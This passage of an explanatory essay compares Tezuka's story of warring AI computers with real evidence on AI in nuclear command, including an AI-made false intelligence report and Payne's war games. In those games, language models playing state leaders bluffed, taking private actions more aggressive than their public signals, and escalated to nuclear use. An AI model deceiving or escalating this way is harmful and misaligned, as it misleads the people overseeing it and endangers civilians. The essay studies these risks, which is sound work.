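Other restraints have weakened in the meantime. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026, and a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty then failed to reach consensus (Asagiri, 2026, *From Nuclear Weapons to Artificial Intelligence, a New Test of Humanity's Restraint*).

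Governments' internal rules may also lag behind their promises. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico, according to Futurism, that he knew of no standing Pentagon guidance on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command and control. A senior official told Politico that the administration supports human control over nuclear weapons.

States that keep these promises cannot give a computer the launch authority that Hallelujah has, but they can still use one to advise the person who decides whether to launch.

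### Machines that only advise

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military. It said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with AI, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed that September in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

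Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which made it look like any other report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely and called off the operation.

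CNN relied on four unnamed sources. One said the episode "almost started a war", but that is one person's opinion, and boarding a cargo ship is far less serious than a nuclear attack. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the mistake happened despite direct human supervision. An analyst chose to use the chatbot, and other people read the report. Keating sees a textbook case of automation bias, the tendency to trust information from automated systems too much and to overlook problems they have not flagged. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a war-gaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their data, and that AI makes it easier for them to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from.

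Keating also cites reporting by the Israeli magazine *+972* on Lavender, an AI system that picked out suspected Hamas members as bombing targets in Gaza. Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its choices, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. This resembles Yamato more closely than the ship incident does, because officers who approved Lavender's targets without checking acted as if it were infallible, whether or not they believed it was.

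At a peace meeting in Assisi that Asagiri attended, the Italian AI researcher Tiziana Catarci pointed out that an operator can formally approve a machine's recommendation without understanding how the machine reached it or being able to challenge it. A government could therefore keep its promise about launch authority even if the person who holds that authority adds nothing to the decision.

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) think that AI could contribute to a nuclear war simply by putting more pressure on fallible people, even if it doesn't launch anything, recommend a strike or mean any harm. One human weakness they describe is psychic numbing, in which feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims.

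In a survey, nearly 3,000 American adults considered an imaginary ground war with Iran. The United States could win by continuing to fight on the ground, or it could end the war sooner, without losing more troops, by launching a nuclear strike on a city. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% supported it. In a separate group, 27.6% supported a strike that would kill two million, only four percentage points fewer for twenty times as many deaths.

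The researchers then presented the two strikes together. Support for killing two million fell to 5.1%, but combined support for the two strikes rose to 40%, because the smaller one now looked moderate. The participants had been given no false information. Slovic and Lin conclude that making AI's information more accurate will not by itself ensure that leaders give enough weight to the suffering behind the numbers. The choice of options can also matter, and an AI adviser that lists them for a President would influence the decision even though the President still makes it.

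It is less clear how much of this danger comes from AI. The survey did not test AI, and human advisers also bring presidents lists of options. AI may well make the problem worse by producing warnings and interpretations faster than anyone can absorb them.

### Language models as rival leaders

In experiments where AI models play heads of state, the same model has both the advisory role and launch authority. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Several of the models tended to escalate simple simulated conflicts.

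In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) designed a longer and more complicated game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers, one ahead in technology and the other stronger in conventional forces. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Some scenarios were about protecting an alliance or winning resources, and in others a government was fighting for survival or feared a first strike. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

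On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and action did not have to match, so the models could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, described only in words, without numbers. Each turn carried a small chance that an accident would replace a model's action with a more aggressive one. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

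In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield rather than the enemy's homeland. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, although one was slowly losing territory.

The rates for each model are below. Each model had 14 chances, because it played 12 games against the others and both sides of one game against itself.

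| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers one case for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2, but only Gemini chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. In the second case, GPT-5.2 had described its strikes as strictly limited to military targets.

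Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than anything else. It was cautious and lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but it won 75% of the games with a deadline and used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them. A safety test without a deadline would have missed this change. Payne suspects that training in harmless behaviour had made the model reluctant to escalate until it faced certain defeat.

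Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. Hallelujah and Danyuba don't give way either. The models' mildest action was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

The models' private reasoning is closer to the story. Claude often deliberately acted more aggressively than it had announced, and GPT-5.2 took this as a sign that its opponent was bad at judging or controlling its own escalation. Similarly, Hallelujah is sure of its own answer, so it has to conclude that Danyuba is defective.

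Unlike Tezuka's computers, the models wrote that they might be wrong. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" on the same turn that it threatened strategic nuclear strikes. So teaching Hallelujah to say that it might be wrong would not have been enough unless it also acted on that doubt.

### How far the games can be trusted

Payne's striking results come from only 21 games, and the rules partly explain the aggression. Accidents could only make an action more aggressive, and they affected 86% of the games. Even rare accidents could affect most games, because a game had about 31 individual decisions on average. With a 5% chance of an accident at each of 30 decisions, the chance of at least one is 79%.

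The instructions pushed the models in the same direction by describing one of the leaders as unpredictable and, in some cases, saying that a model's opportunity might not come again. The models were also playing to win territory in games that always ended with a winner. A real leader would have to consider a living population and could count a draw as a great success.

The results also don't isolate the effect of the deadlines. Payne acknowledges that each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so the crisis itself may explain some of the change. Payne did not have people play the same game, so it is hard to tell how much of the aggression comes from the models and how much from the rules. Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account,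 the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and more sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

Payne published the code and the results, so others can rerun the tournament with gentler rules and newer models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) also covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Payne does not claim that anyone wants language models to make nuclear decisions. The games provide evidence about what such models might recommend under pressure, but they do not estimate how likely a war is.

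### Can a threat frighten a machine?

Nuclear deterrence works by making an opponent afraid of what will happen if it attacks. ICAN thinks deterrence loses this psychological foundation as AI does more of the interpreting, because fear cannot restrain an algorithm, although people can hack it or feed it false data. ICAN also says that luck and individual acts of caution, not deterrence, have prevented nuclear war so far, and that the only reliable answer is to abolish the weapons.

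Payne's games lend this some support. After one side took a nuclear action, whether a signal or a strike, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time, and only 18% of the time when the action reached tactical nuclear use.

But a machine can be deterred without feeling fear if it values survival and correctly judges how much damage a war would do. ICAN's argument applies better to a machine that, like Hallelujah, fails to do one or the other. As long as people keep launch authority, fear can also still deter them, even if AI shapes their beliefs about the danger.

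### The case for automation

Humans are not obviously good at nuclear command. They get tired and panic, and Slovic and Lin's survey suggests that many would support killing 100,000 civilians to shorten a war. Petrov made the right call, but he put the odds at fifty-fifty. A program that combined the satellite and radar data might have reached the same conclusion more confidently, and fatigue would not have affected it.

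Keating says automation tends to reduce the total number of errors, though people then cause a larger share of those that remain. Software might also have caught the false report about the Chinese ship by comparing its claims with the original intelligence. GPT-5.2's long game against itself shows that a model can slowly lose without escalating.

A more troubling argument is that automation could make threats more believable. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) is about how AI could make nuclear threats more effective. In their earlier experiments, as Payne summarises them, threats backed by automated systems seemed to gain credibility because people had less control over them. The makers of the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* reasoned the same way. The advantage disappears if the machine makes a mistake, because nobody can stop it from carrying out the threat.

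Chatham House also notes that peacetime data may not resemble data from a crisis, and that there are no records of a full nuclear war for a machine to learn from. GPT-5.2's behaviour under a deadline shows that good conduct in calm conditions can be a poor predictor of conduct in a crisis.

The case for using machines to check warnings is therefore much stronger than the case for letting them launch missiles. A mistaken launch cannot be undone, whereas if a program wrongly advises a President to wait, the country may lose its land-based missiles but can still retaliate from its submarines.

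### The story's steps compared

| Step in "Future" | Nearest real evidence | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Computers govern the cities | AI assists with intelligence and advice | Poor |
| People stop questioning the computers | Lavender's approvals and the false report about the ship | Good in part |
| Two computers disagree, and neither gives way | Payne's games, in which no model ever made a concession | Good, but only in simulation |
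| The computers launch the weapons | Perimeter, which left the last decision to duty officers | Poor |
| Nobody overrides the computers | Petrov, and the officials who stopped the boarding | Poor |

Tezuka's story differs most from reality in giving the computers formal power. No government has delegated launch authority to AI, and the United States and China have said they will not. People have also overruled machines in time, as Petrov did alone at night and the American officials did with aircraft already in the air. Both cases depended on someone who thought the machine could be wrong and had time to check.

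The story is much better where Tezuka describes trust. The Israeli officers who approved Lavender's targets kept the authority to refuse, as did everyone who read the false report about the ship. In Yamato, people gave up that authority and then lost the habit of using their judgment. People in a real state could lose the habit before they give up the authority, so a President might still read out the nuclear codes without judging whether to launch.
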